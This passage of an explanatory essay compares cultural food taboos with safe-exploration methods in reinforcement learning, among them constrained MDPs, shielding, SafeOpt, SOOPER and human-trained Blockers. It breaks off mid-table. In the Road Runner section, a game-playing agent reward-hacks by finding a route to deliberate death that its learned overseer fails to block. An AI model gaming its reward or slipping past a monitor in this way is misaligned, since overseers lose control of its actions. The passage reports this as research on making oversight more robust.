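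These cases weaken the idea that culture protects children mainly by forbidding dangerous trials. They fit better with a narrower claim, that culture forbids trials mainly when children can't readily learn from the harm. A child can learn from a knife because it cuts at once, in plain view, and usually not very deep. The harm from poisoned fish and half-soaked cassava is harder to learn from, and people rely on rules for those. The case of the girl on Vanatinai shows that the distinction isn't clean, and nobody has tested whether societies actually sort their dangers this way.

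### Customs that harm

The Fijian taboos are also an unusually favourable case, because Henrich and Henrich suspected that fish poisoning was a threat on Yasawa before they studied the taboos. Anthropologists who look for customs where a poison is a known threat will tend to find useful ones, and people whose customs failed disastrously may not have survived to be studied.

Even on Yasawa, some avoidances protect nobody. During pregnancy, 19% of women avoided freshwater eels, which are not toxic. Henrich and Henrich suggest that these women had heard conflicting advice and extended the rule about moray eels to a similar-looking animal. Consistent with this, women who avoided freshwater eels agreed with the village consensus on other foods slightly less often than other women did (87% of the time versus 93%).

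Elsewhere, food taboos deprive people of foods they need. In fishing households in Komodo, Indonesia, mothers withhold fish from small children for fear of allergies and upset stomachs. *Dietary diversity and fish consumption of mothers and their children* found that in the wet season, 32% of mothers ate fish when their child did not. These taboos pass from mother to daughter, as the Fijian ones do. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites studies from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women avoid milk, eggs, fruit and vegetables, and links such taboos to undernourished mothers and fetuses.

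Experience can seem to confirm a false taboo. In the Eastern Cape of South Africa, some women blamed ringworm and weak immunity in local children on mothers who had eaten fish, potatoes or peaches while pregnant. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports no established link between the foods and the harms, but children fall ill often enough that anyone looking for a broken taboo to blame will find one. Women who keep the taboo don't eat the foods while pregnant, so they miss the experience that could correct their belief. This is the hot stove effect, and it holds even if none of them ever had a bad experience with the foods.

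A custom's survival is therefore weak evidence that it protects anyone. *Tradition is smarter than you are* is sympathetic to Henrich but says we have no way to tell useful traditions from those that have merely been passed down. Outsiders can sometimes tell by measuring a toxin or counting illnesses, but the people deciding whether to eat the fish usually can't.

### Whether people copy on faith

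Henrich argues that customs can protect people who don't understand them. He also makes the stronger claim that natural selection favoured people who trust inherited practice over their own judgement, and that this trust is how practices like cassava processing survive.

Mercier and Morin offer the best challenge in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* They point out that the laborious early steps have the obvious benefits of removing the bitterness and preventing immediate sickness. Only the final wait of a few days removes the last traces of poison, which do their damage slowly. Darna Dufour, the anthropologist whose cyanide measurements Henrich relies on, told them that the wait also gives the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that Tukanoans prefer. Waiting takes time but no work, so a woman who skipped it would save little effort and get worse bread.

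If that is right, Henrich's experimenting mother would have gone back to the old recipe within a week because she preferred the bread, not because of faith or cyanide. Mercier and Morin admit they can't rule out that Tukanoans first copied the wait and then came to like the result. They suggest giving both kinds of bread to people from other cultures to see which they prefer.

A reader replied with an outbreak that Rosling investigated in 1981. According to Rosling, everyone knew that the local cassava needed three days of processing, yet nobody had heard of anyone being poisoned. Then the government offered high prices, and farmers who had sold all their processed cassava came home so hungry that they ate roots straight from the field. Mercier answered that these were not South Americans and that the symptoms seemed to be acute, in which case people could plausibly have known why raw cassava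 was dangerous. But Rosling was describing a paralytic disease that nobody there recognised. The case favours Henrich on that point, since people had kept a protective rule without any memory of the harm it prevented, although they broke it when they were hungry enough.

A forum comment, *Manioc poisoning in Africa vs. indigenous Amazonian cultures*, objects that cassava poisoning is easy to notice because dizziness and vomiting begin within four to six hours. Henrich grants this for acute poisoning, but his argument is about slow poisoning. The comment also suggests that Tukanoans may have evolved to tolerate more cyanide, which would make their good health weaker evidence that their cooking removes it. The comment offers no evidence for this. Either way, Dufour's measurements show that the cyanide falls at each stage.

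Henrich's later commentary, *Cultural evolution* (2021), discusses a study of what Hadza hunters understand about their bows and concludes that sophisticated technology can evolve without complete causal understanding. Few critics would deny this. Mercier and Morin's explanation of why people keep a step in a process requires only partial understanding or a preference for the result, such as good bread.

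How such practices began is even less clear. Scott Alexander's 2019 review of *The Secret of Our Success* complains that Henrich does little to demystify the phrase "cultural evolution". The Fijian taboos would look the same today whether they started with a woman who noticed that big fish made people ill, a chance avoidance that spread because others copied healthy mothers, or a mistaken explanation for a stillbirth that happened to blame the right fish.

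Henrich and Henrich think learners keep the taboos accurate by checking what their families taught them against what respected older women say. In Bukama, the third village, about three-quarters of adults work at a luxury hotel, and no woman there mentioned learning from a wise woman. Henrich and Henrich predict that if this checking preserves the taboos, Bukama's should match the toxic fish less closely over the next few generations.

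## Benchmark tests of algorithms that limit harm

Henrich and Henrich had to reconstruct past poisonings from women's memories. In a simulated benchmark, a program instead records every harmful event during learning, and researchers can rerun the learning process with one part of the algorithm changed. But someone has to decide beforehand what counts as harm and how much of it the learner may cause.

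### Reward, cost and a budget

Most of these benchmarks use a constrained Markov decision process, a framework that Eitan Altman introduced in 1999. It adds one or more costs to an ordinary Markov decision process and limits the expected total of each. The learner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that stay within these limits.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast or slowly. A fast run earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 5, and a slow run earns 6 at a cost of 1. If the expected cost per run must not exceed 2, always driving fast breaks the limit, while always driving slowly stays 1 below it. If the robot drives fast with probability p, its expected cost is 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. This equals 2 when p is 1/4, which gives an expected reward of 7. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that the best policy may have to be random in this way, because a fixed choice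 cannot always meet the limits exactly.

Another way to find the mixture is to subtract a penalty of λ from the reward for each unit of cost. A fast run then scores 10 − 5λ and a slow one 6 − λ. The robot should always drive fast if λ is below 1 and always drive slowly if it is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, the two are equally good, so the robot can mix them. This penalty is called the Lagrange multiplier. It also measures how much reward the robot would gain per unit of extra budget. With a budget of 3 instead of 2, the robot could drive fast half the time and earn 8 instead of 7.

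The mixture meets the budget only on average. A quarter of the runs reach 5, two and a half times the budget. If every run had to stay within 2, the robot could only drive slowly and would earn 6. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the same framework can express a ban on any violation by sending the learner to a permanent failure state with a heavy penalty the first time it breaks the rule, in effect a trap that the designer adds to the simulation.

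### Raising the price until the learner complies

If the probabilities are known and there are few states, a computer can solve for the best policy directly. A learner that has to find out by trial usually adjusts the price as it goes. The Lagrangian method repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and measure its reward and cost.
2. Change the policy so as to increase the reward minus λ times the cost.
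3. Raise λ if the measured cost was above the budget, and lower it if the cost was below, but never to less than zero. The change is a step size α times the difference.

Suppose the robot starts with a penalty weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, and always picks the speed that is worth more at the current weight. Each fast round goes 3 over budget and raises the weight by 0.3. After four fast rounds the weight is 1.2, and the robot switches to driving slowly. Each slow round lowers the weight by 0.1, so from then on the robot drives fast about once in four rounds, and its average cost settles at 2.

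But the first four rounds cause 20 units of harm against a budget of 8, and the robot never makes up for the excess. The excess of 12 equals the penalty weight reached, 1.2, divided by the step size. A larger step size would reduce the excess but make the weight swing more widely. Starting with a weight of 1 would have avoided nearly all of the excess, but a designer would have needed to know the answer in advance to choose that weight. The method therefore limits harm reliably only towards the end of learning.

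### Small steps inside the budget

Joshua Achiam and colleagues published constrained policy optimization in 2017, an algorithm designed to keep harm within a set limit throughout training. After running the current policy, the algorithm estimates how small changes to it would affect reward and harm. It then considers only policies close to the current one and picks the one with the highest predicted reward among those predicted to stay within the limit. If no nearby policy qualifies, it reduces harm first. The new policy has to be close because the estimates come from runs of the old one and become less reliable as the policies' choices diverge.

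Suppose the robot can change its probability of driving fast by at most 0.1 per update. If it starts by always driving slowly, its expected cost rises from 1 to 1.4, 1.8 and then 2, and never exceeds the budget. If it starts by driving fast half the time, its expected cost falls from 3 to 2.6, 2.2 and then 2, so it is over budget for three rounds. A learner in a benchmark normally starts with a random policy, which can be far over budget, and the learner's estimates contain errors. Constrained policy optimization limits harm during learning only approximately, and only after the learner has reached a policy that meets the budget.

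### Predicting harm and blocking it

A safety critic predicts how likely an action is to lead to harm, now or later. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (2024) describes Recovery RL, a method that combines a critic with two policies, one for the task and one for getting out of danger. The task policy proposes an action, and the learner takes it if the critic's risk estimate is below a threshold. Otherwise, the recovery policy chooses the action. The critic keeps learning from what happens.

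The critic learns to give an action that directly causes harm a value of 1, and any other action the value of the next action multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, driving off a cliff has a value of 1, the move before it 0.9, and the move before that 0.81. If the threshold is 0.8, the recovery policy takes over at the earliest of these moves, while there may still be room to turn.

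This can prevent harm during learning, but *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) argues that the critic needs examples of harm to learn from. A critic trained on data without falls has no basis for giving any action a high value. The examples must come from the learner's own accidents or from a record of earlier ones that somebody provides.

Shielding replaces the learned prediction with a checker based on explicit rules. In the version Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues proposed in 2018, designers write a rule and a simplified model of how actions change the situation. A program computes in advance the states from which the learner can always follow the rule. During learning, the shield allows actions that keep the learner within those states and replaces the others.

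For example, a robot that can brake at 1 m/s² needs 2 metres to stop from 2 m/s and 4.5 metres to stop from 3 m/s. If it is 2.5 metres from a wall, the shield lets it continue at 2 m/s but not speed up to 3 m/s. This protects the robot from the start of training, even while its policy is random. But if a wet floor halves its braking, the robot needs 4 metres to stop from 2 m/s. The shield still allows that speed, and the robot hits the wall.

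A more recent design by Cai, Zhang and Wang, in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, divides the work in the same way. One part of the system seeks reward and explores freely, while a "guardian" changes the actions that part proposes into ones that obey the rules.

### Safety Gym and its successor

Researchers at OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019 so that others could compare safe exploration algorithms on the same tasks. A simulated robot moves around a flat area, senses nearby objects, and receives reward for getting closer to a goal and a bonus for reaching it. Hazards add to a separate cost. One standard measure is the cost rate, the total cost during training divided by the number of steps, which includes harm early in training even if the final policy is safe.

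Jiaming Ji and colleagues published a successor, Safety-Gymnasium, in 2023. Each of its navigation tasks combines a robot, a job and a level of difficulty. The "point" robot can turn on the spot, while the "car" has two separately driven wheels and is harder to steer. In the second level of the Goal task, the robot must reach a green pillar without entering pits or moving fragile vases. In the Button task, it must press the correct one of four buttons while objects circle around it. Other tasks reward a walking robot for speed but add a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. With the commonly used budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, the robot may exceed the limit on 2.5% of them.

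### COX-Q and the cost of collecting data

Many of the algorithms tested on these benchmarks are on-policy, meaning they learn only from runs of their current policy. Off-policy algorithms also reuse old runs, so they need fewer trials. But they often explore with a different policy from the one they are improving, and a budget for the improved policy does not limit harm from the exploring one.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) presents an algorithm called COX-Q. At each step, it shifts the action from the policy's usual choice towards one that might earn more reward. While the predicted cost is within the limit, only the reward determines the direction of the shift. When the predicted cost is above the limit, COX-Q removes any part of the shift predicted to raise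 the cost or lower the reward.

COX-Q also shortens the shift to keep the predicted cost within the limit. If the predicted cost is 8, the limit is 10 and each unit of shift adds 4, the shift can be at most 0.5. The method relies on its cost predictions, and learners tend to underestimate cost because they favour actions whose cost they have underestimated. COX-Q therefore combines five cost predictors and, in some tasks, discards their lowest values.

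On the speed-limit tasks, COX-Q kept its training cost near or below the budget and its test cost close to zero, over ten training runs per task. (The paper gives that budget as 5 in one place and 25 in another.) On the navigation tasks, the new way of exploring made little difference because reward and cost conflicted on fewer than 10% of early steps. Harmful events were also so rare that the predictors underestimated cost early on, and COX-Q exceeded the limit until the predictors improved.

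Li and colleagues then tested driving in simulated traffic. The table shows the number of collisions and other unsafe events in training, then the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives. CPPOPID and SACLag adjust a penalty for unsafe events, CAL uses deliberately high estimates of those events, and ORAC explores optimistically without a limit on them during training.

| Algorithm | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction |
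|---|---|---|---|
| CPPOPID | 3,697 / 331 | 4,969 / 183 | 5,513 / 195 |
| SACLag | 1,570 / 194 | 1,755 / 33 | 1,965 / 55 |
| CAL | 1,544 / 186 | 739 / 23 | 1,675 / 36 |
| ORAC | 3,215 / 97 | 3,589 / 18 | 3,837 / 28 |
| COX-Q | 1,665 / 99 | 1,123 / 12 | 1,794 / 21 |

COX-Q had at most about half as many accidents in training as ORAC, and its final policy was about as safe. ORAC's final policy ran out of time on 887 of its 2,000 overtaking drives, which COX-Q's never did. But CAL had the fewest accidents in training in all three scenarios, so COX-Q's advantage over CAL is in its final policy. Each algorithm was trained only once per scenario because training took so long, so a difference like 12 collisions against 18 could easily be luck.

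Even by the better figures, the algorithm drove very badly. Each step lasts a quarter of a second, so training at the intersection took about 35 hours of simulated driving, with an accident roughly every two minutes. The trained policy still had 14 collisions or off-road accidents in 2,000 drives, whereas the stated cost limit corresponds to about two. Li and colleagues deliberately set the limit that low to keep the algorithm in the mode that resolves conflicts between reward and cost.

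### SHAPO and rare bad runs

In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) define safe exploration as keeping the total cost of training low while learning a good policy. They also want to avoid policies that have a low average cost but occasionally produce a run with a very high one, as the robot that drives fast a quarter of the time does.

SHAPO adds a step to existing on-policy algorithms. Before each update, it finds a small change to the policy that should make it perform worse. It then moves the original policy in the direction that would improve this worse version. The reasoning is that a policy based on little data may be as bad as the worse version, so the update should help in that case too.

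In a simple case, SHAPO makes the learner respond more strongly to rare bad actions and less strongly to rare good ones. Suppose a policy draws its actions from a bell curve, and one action falls three standard deviations from the mean. An ordinary update multiplies 3 by how much better or worse than average the action turned out. With the setting Mani and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, SHAPO replaces the 3 with about 3.9 if the action was bad and 2.3 if it was good.

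The researchers added SHAPO to four algorithms, including constrained policy optimization and a Lagrangian method. They trained each version five times on two Safety Gym tasks, for 10 million steps with a safety budget of 10, and on two walking tasks in which every fall counted as a failure. One of the four algorithms could not be used for walking, where the budget was zero. SHAPO improved safety, reward or both on every task. It also made the least safe runs safer, but on the harder walking task the least safe 5% still ended in a fall. SHAPO increased training time on one of the Safety Gym tasks from 85 minutes to 100.

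These learners still begin with a random policy and learn about falling from their own falls. The budget also permits much harm in total. Safety Gym runs last 1,000 steps, so a learner that kept exactly to a cost of 10 per run would accumulate a cost of 100,000 over 10 million steps.

### Learning without ever leaving the safe area

Lim and colleagues set the stricter goal of visiting no unsafe states during training. Their method, safe-support Q-learning, collects data only with a safe starting policy, which must be random enough to try different actions within the safe area. SafeOpt and SOOPER, which researchers have tried on physical machines, also rely on something already known to be safe.

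Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, which is the total reward that can follow it. A learner that never sees an accident may greatly overestimate the value of untried actions. Lim and colleagues counter this by penalising departures from the safe policy. The learned policy's probability for each action is the safe policy's probability multiplied by e to the power Q/λ, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here Q is the action's estimated value and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

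Suppose the safe policy takes action A 59% of the time and B 40%, and the algorithm assigns an untried action C a probability of 1% so that the penalty is defined. If the estimated values are 1 for A, 2 for B and a mistaken 3 for C, and λ is 1, the learned policy takes A 34% of the time, B 62% and C 4%. It shifts towards B, the better of the two known actions, and rarely takes C, despite its higher estimated value. With λ at 0.5, it would take C 13% of the time. Because the learned policy can still take an untried action, any guarantee covers only the collection of data.

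Lim and colleagues used two small tests. The first was FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes, for which they wrote a safe policy by hand that never stepped towards a hole. The second was CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and they counted a tilt of more than 9 degrees as unsafe. The safe policy here came from a standard controller or recorded runs of it. In most versions, the learner ended up better than the policy it had learned from. Among policies that balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, the learner's tilted it least.

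The method did worst on CartPole when the cart could push with any force and the safe policy was an imitation of recorded runs. The learner was so cautious that it balanced the pole poorly. Because such an imitation may leave the safe area, Lim and colleagues did not let it act during training and trained the learner only on the recordings. This version most resembles learning from a demonstrator, and its poor result shows how much the method depends on a good copy of the demonstrator's behavior.

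### A person who blocks the fatal move

A person may still recognise a bad move when it is about to happen, even if nobody can write down the rules or a safe policy. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested how well this works with programs learning to play Atari games. They defined one outcome in each of three games as a catastrophe: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

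One of the researchers spent about four and a half hours watching every frame as a program played a slowed-down game. Whenever the program was about to cause a catastrophe, the researcher blocked the move, substituted a safe one, and gave the program a penalty. A second program, the Blocker, learned to imitate these decisions. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little. It then took over from the human for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, which ran at full speed.

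Programs without an overseer caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With the overseer and then the Blocker, programs caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other learning programs, including one previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues let some programs carry out catastrophic actions and gave them a large penalty each time. The penalties lowered the rate of catastrophes but never to zero. Catastrophes continued in Pong because once a program had learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it had no recent experience of the penalty, and further learning gradually overwrote what it knew. Its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting such moves when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice,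 which suggests that a learner of this kind needs protection for as long as it keeps learning.

### The Road Runner failure

In Road Runner, programs can earn more points by dying at the right moment, because they then repeat part of the easy first level instead of struggling with the second. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably been trained on too few scenes like this to recognise the danger. Deaths rose almost to the level of a program with no overseer.

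The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the 20,000 example frames and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This was one-fiftieth of the 0.005 rate without oversight, but it still meant about 100 deaths per million frames.

An ordinary classifier makes occasional mistakes on the cases it happens to receive, but the Blocker faced a learner that tried millions of moves and received points whenever it found a mistake. The Blocker therefore had to be right even in situations that no person had shown it. Human overseers can correct themselves when something new happens, but the Blocker had replaced them so that nobody had to watch.

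All the catastrophes in the study were also easy to prevent at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle can always move up just before it gets too low. Losing a point is different because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames earlier, and an overseer would have to understand the game to block it.

### How much labour oversight takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time by multiplying the seconds needed per frame, the number of frames per attempted catastrophe, and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 frames and 120 examples, which comes to a little over four hours.

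Collecting the 120 examples took little time because the program was bad at first and kept attempting the forbidden move. After it learned to avoid the bottom of the screen, it attempted the move only about once every 100,000 frames. At that rate, an overseer would need 110 days to collect the same number of examples, so training a Blocker takes longer when the learner is already safer.

Dangers that appear late in training also require a lot of human watching time. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, a program might take 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that someone would have to watch for a year or more, and at the pace of the Pong test it would take about two and a half years without a break. They suggest starting with programs that seek out catastrophes early, while someone is watching, or calling the overseer only when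 the program nears unfamiliar territory. The second method is similar to that of the agents in the proofs that ask an adviser about unfamiliar situations, and it has the same weakness.

### Later ways of using human effort

Having people judge predicted accidents instead of preventing real ones can save labour. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) had 20 contractors explore a simulated three-dimensional arena for eight hours each, collecting apples and keeping away from the edge. From these 160 hours, a network learned to predict what the agent would see after any series of actions. Another contractor spent ten hours rating short clips generated by the network, giving low scores to clips in which the agent was near the edge. The agent then planned its route by predicting the results of 128 possible series of actions and following the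 best one for a while.

The agent ate two of the three apples on average. Including the contractors' own falls, the process led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and most of the remaining falls were the contractors'. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall, the agent was about as safe as before. It could learn to avoid the edge from people who had never gone over it, because someone had marked being near the edge as bad. However, the process took 170 hours of human work, which is a lot for a task with one arena and three apples.

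Other researchers kept the human supervisor but tried to learn more from each intervention. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), HG-DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over, and the learner then imitates the corrections. RLIF treats each takeover as a penalty, so the corrections need not be especially good. HIL-SERL stores corrected moves alongside earlier demonstrations and learns from both. *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) reports that takeovers are usually frequent early in training and become rarer as the policy improves.

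A supervisor must keep watching even when they rarely have to act, and *From Learning to Mastery* (2025), a paper on learning to drive, identifies this burden as an obstacle to using such methods on a large scale. *UniIntervene++* gives more of this work to a second learned agent, which decides when to take over, what to do and when to return control, while a person remains as a last resort. This closely resembles the 2017 division of work between the Blocker and its overseer, except that the person remains involved.

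### How far simulated results carry over

Li and colleagues ended each simulated drive at the first accident, partly because learning suffered otherwise. When they let drives continue after an accident, cars that had left the road stayed off it until time ran out, and the program's memory filled with useless experience. The learner thus depends on the simulator putting the car back on the road right after a crash. Many proofs assume such resets, but a real car does not get them.

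Researchers also train many versions of an algorithm before they report one. Mani and colleagues, for example, started from algorithms that were already tuned and searched for good values of SHAPO's two settings. In a simulator, these trial runs take only computing time. A physical robot would fall during each of them, and a comparison of harm in the final training runs would not count those falls.

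The cost signal contains knowledge supplied by its designers. In an early version of the driving task, Li and colleagues gave collisions a higher cost than driving off the road. The program learned to leave the road instead of learning to avoid collisions, which made sense given those costs but was not the intended behaviour. They eventually gave all accidents the same cost. A forager is given no such number, and the benchmarks do not test whether a learner would recognise a kind of harm that its designers forgot to score.

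Many of the algorithms learn about harms by causing them, even the harms that the benchmarks score. Rahtz and colleagues describe the ordinary learner as one that must drive off a cliff to learn not to. The methods that can prevent harm from the first step rely on people to supply the missing knowledge, through a shield's rules, a safe starting policy, or an overseer's decisions.

A few thousand test runs provide little evidence about rare disasters. COX-Q's policy never left the road in its 2,000 test drives at the T-junction. But if it actually left the road once in every 670 drives on average, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 2,000 without doing so. At that rate, a fleet making a million such drives could leave the road about 1,500 times.

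## Trials on physical machines

The algorithm with the fewest accidents at the simulated intersection still had 739 while learning, which would be unacceptable with a real car. Trials on physical machines therefore start from something people already know to be safe, such as a setting, a policy or a person who can take over. They also have far fewer runs than simulations.

### Testing only settings that pass a pessimistic check

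SafeOpt, which Sui and three colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a machine by trying one setting after another. It needs a first setting known to be safe, a score measurable in each trial, a threshold the score must not fall below, and a limit on how quickly the score can change as the setting changes.

Suppose a controller has one dial, and a setting is safe if its safety score is at least 0.4. The measured score at 5.0 is 1.0, and the score changes by at most 2 per unit on the dial. The dial must move at least 0.3 units for the score to fall by 0.6 to the threshold, so every setting from 4.7 to 5.3 must be safe. If a test at 5.3 then gives 0.9, the same calculation extends the safe range by another 0.25 units, to 5.55. Because measurements are noisy, the calculation should start from a pessimistic figure. If the true score at 5.0 could be as low as 0.8, only settings within 0.2 of 5.0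 qualify.

SafeOpt gets its pessimistic scores from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every untested setting a bell curve of likely scores. The curve widens with distance from the settings the machine has tried. In a common version, the pessimistic score is the expected score minus two standard deviations, and a setting passes if this is at or above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.4, a setting with an expected score of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2 passes, since its pessimistic score is 0.5. A setting with an expected score of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 fails, because its pessimistic score is 0.2. Among the settings that pass, SafeOpt looks for those that might be the best and those whose results might allow new neighbours to pass, and it tests whichever of these has the most uncertain score.

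Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to use SafeOpt on a physical robot, in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. Their robot was a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a small four-rotor helicopter, which had to move one metre in a five-second trial. SafeOpt adjusted two numbers: how strongly the drone reacted to its distance from the target, and how strongly it reacted to its own speed. There were 10,000 possible combinations, some of which would have crashed the drone. With the starting combination, the drone was stable but flew poorly.

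In 30 trials the score never fell below the threshold, and the drone ended up moving quickly and smoothly. A standard search without the safety check would have started with the combination whose score was most uncertain, and that combination makes the drone unstable.

The check still leaves some risk. Even if the model is right, a setting that only just passes has about a 2.3% chance of being below the threshold. Thirty independent tests of such settings would have about an even chance of including at least one below the threshold, although many settings pass by a wider margin. The model may also be wrong. Berkenkamp and colleagues replaced the explicit limit on the slope with the Gaussian process's assumptions about how quickly performance changes, and they had to choose those assumptions before they had any data. If performance changes faster than they assumed, the check can pass unsafe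 settings.

### Safe regions that are cut off

Suppose that on the same dial every setting between 6 and 7 is unsafe, and the best settings are above 7. As the learner approaches 6, the score falls towards 0.4 and the steps it can certify as safe shrink to nothing. To certify 7 from a test at 6, it would need a score of 2.4 there, which it will never get. It therefore never finds the better settings, however many tests it makes. For this reason, Berkenkamp and colleagues guarantee only that the learner will find the best setting it can reach safely.

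More caution can keep a learner from reaching better policies. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical guarantee of a nearly optimal result, but only among policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies. Every policy on the path must be safe by a certain margin. A larger margin can cut a narrow connection between two safe regions and leave the learner in the region with worse policies.

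Knowledge from someone else can solve this problem when further testing can't. If another operator has already run the machine at 7.5, the learner can add that setting to its starting points and explore from there. Similarly, a forager who only tries mushrooms that closely resemble familiar ones may never find a good species that looks different, unless a neighbour brings one home.

### Returning to a safe starting policy

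SafeOpt suits machines with a few adjustable numbers. Two numbers with 100 possible values each give 10,000 combinations, but ten give 10^20, and a neural network has far more than ten. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) start from a safe policy instead of a safe setting. Their algorithm, SOOPER, plans optimistically with a learned model of the world but returns to the safe starting policy when the possible harm gets too high.

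Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in this run to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes the action and then lets the safe policy finish the run. The estimate includes a penalty for every step on which the model is uncertain. If the total is below the budget, the learner takes the action. Otherwise the safe policy acts.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the learner has already used 4. The model predicts that another 3 will be used after the next action, and the penalty for uncertainty is 2. The total is 9, so the learner goes ahead. In less familiar territory the penalty might be 4, which would bring the total to 11, and the safe policy would take over. The learner therefore takes an action only if the safe policy could probably still finish within the budget afterwards.

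Between runs, the learner practises inside its own model, where crashes do no harm. It gets a bonus for visiting places where the model is uncertain, so it plans informative real runs. Each imagined run ends when the safe policy would have taken over, and the learner is credited with a low estimate of what that policy would have earned from there. If the safe policy would earn 20 and the learner can safely earn 35, the learner does better by planning a route that never triggers the takeover. In simulated tests, takeovers became rarer during training. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, the learner continued to incur high costs on two tasks.

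The safety theorem states that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, including the first. A second theorem states that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes if the world is regular enough. Both theorems need strong assumptions:

- The world's behaviour, the rewards and the costs all change smoothly, within limits that the designers know.
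- Random disturbances follow a bell curve.
- The true world is always among those the model considers plausible.
- The starting policy is safe in every world that seemed plausible at the outset.

Most of the prior knowledge enters through the last assumption. The starting policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data, and it helps the agent learn as well as keeping it safe. In a simulated navigation task, learners that used a safe backup but otherwise started from scratch failed to learn the task in 200 episodes. SOOPER, which improved on the starting policy instead of replacing it, succeeded.

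### The race car trials

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in its controls and in the cameras that tracked it. The starting policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the car eventually earned about twice as much reward as the starting policy, and the average cost stayed within the budget throughout. In a second trial, the starting policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving, and the car again improved while its average cost stayed within the budget.

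The results are averages over the five repetitions, not counts of violations, so a single run could have gone well over the budget. The cost of hitting a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy at impact, and leaving the arena adds a penalty. The car could therefore have bumped tyres gently and still stayed within the budget.

### Plans that must be safe in every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues' method, published in May 2026, replaces the uncertainty penalty with a set of models, each a different plausible account of how the machine behaves. It allows a plan only if the plan's expected cost under every model is within the budget minus a margin.

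Suppose the budget is 10, the margin is 1, and five models predict that a plan will use 4, 5, 6, 7 and 12. The average, 6.8, is within the budget even with the margin, but the learner rejects the plan because the fifth model predicts 12. The learner resembles the pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, which plans for the worst case among its most probable models.

A finite set of models can be enough because, with enough random samples, at least one is probably close to the real machine. A plan that is safe in that model by some margin is also safe on the machine. If each sample has a 10% chance of being close enough, the chance that none of 29 samples is close enough is below 5%.

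In the theorem, however, the chance that a sample is close enough shrinks exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the machine's state. If that chance is 10% for one quantity, it is one in ten million for seven, and the learner would need about 30 million samples. Vignola and colleagues note that this is a worst-case figure and that far fewer samples worked in practice.

The method requires each plan to pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty, whereas SOOPER gives a bonus for uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe plan already meets the minimum, the learner follows it. If no safe plan can meet it, exploration ends because, according to the theory, little is left to learn within the region the learner can reach.

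For their hardware trial, Vignola and colleagues used the same kind of race car, whose state has seven variables. They replaced the Gaussian processes, which become too slow with so much data, with five neural networks, and they acknowledge that the theorems do not carry over to this version. They trained the networks on 25,000 steps recorded while a safe but mediocre policy drove the car. The car then drove 75 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment three times.

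The car earned more reward than it had at the start, and its average cost stayed within a limit that allowed minor contact with the tyres. A version that checked only the average prediction of the five networks had higher costs during training. Both versions started with the same data and networks, so the difference probably comes from requiring all five to predict safety. But there were only three repetitions, and even if none of the 225 episodes had ended in a serious crash, the true rate could still be about one in 75.

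### Robots that learn from demonstrations and corrections

Unlike the race cars, which learned without anyone correcting them as they drove, robot arms often have a person beside them who shows them the task first and takes over when they go wrong. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, which trains one or two arms this way on delicate tasks such as fitting computer parts.

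An operator first records examples of success and failure to train a program that detects whether the robot has completed the task. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. Next, the robot practises, earning a reward only when it succeeds, while the operator watches and can take control with a hand-held device to correct it. The robot's learning algorithm stores these corrections with the demonstrations and draws half of its training examples from them.

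The table compares a robot trained with HIL-SERL to one that only imitated people but received a similar number of demonstrations and corrections. Success rates are from 100 test trials per task.

| Task | Training time | Imitation only | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
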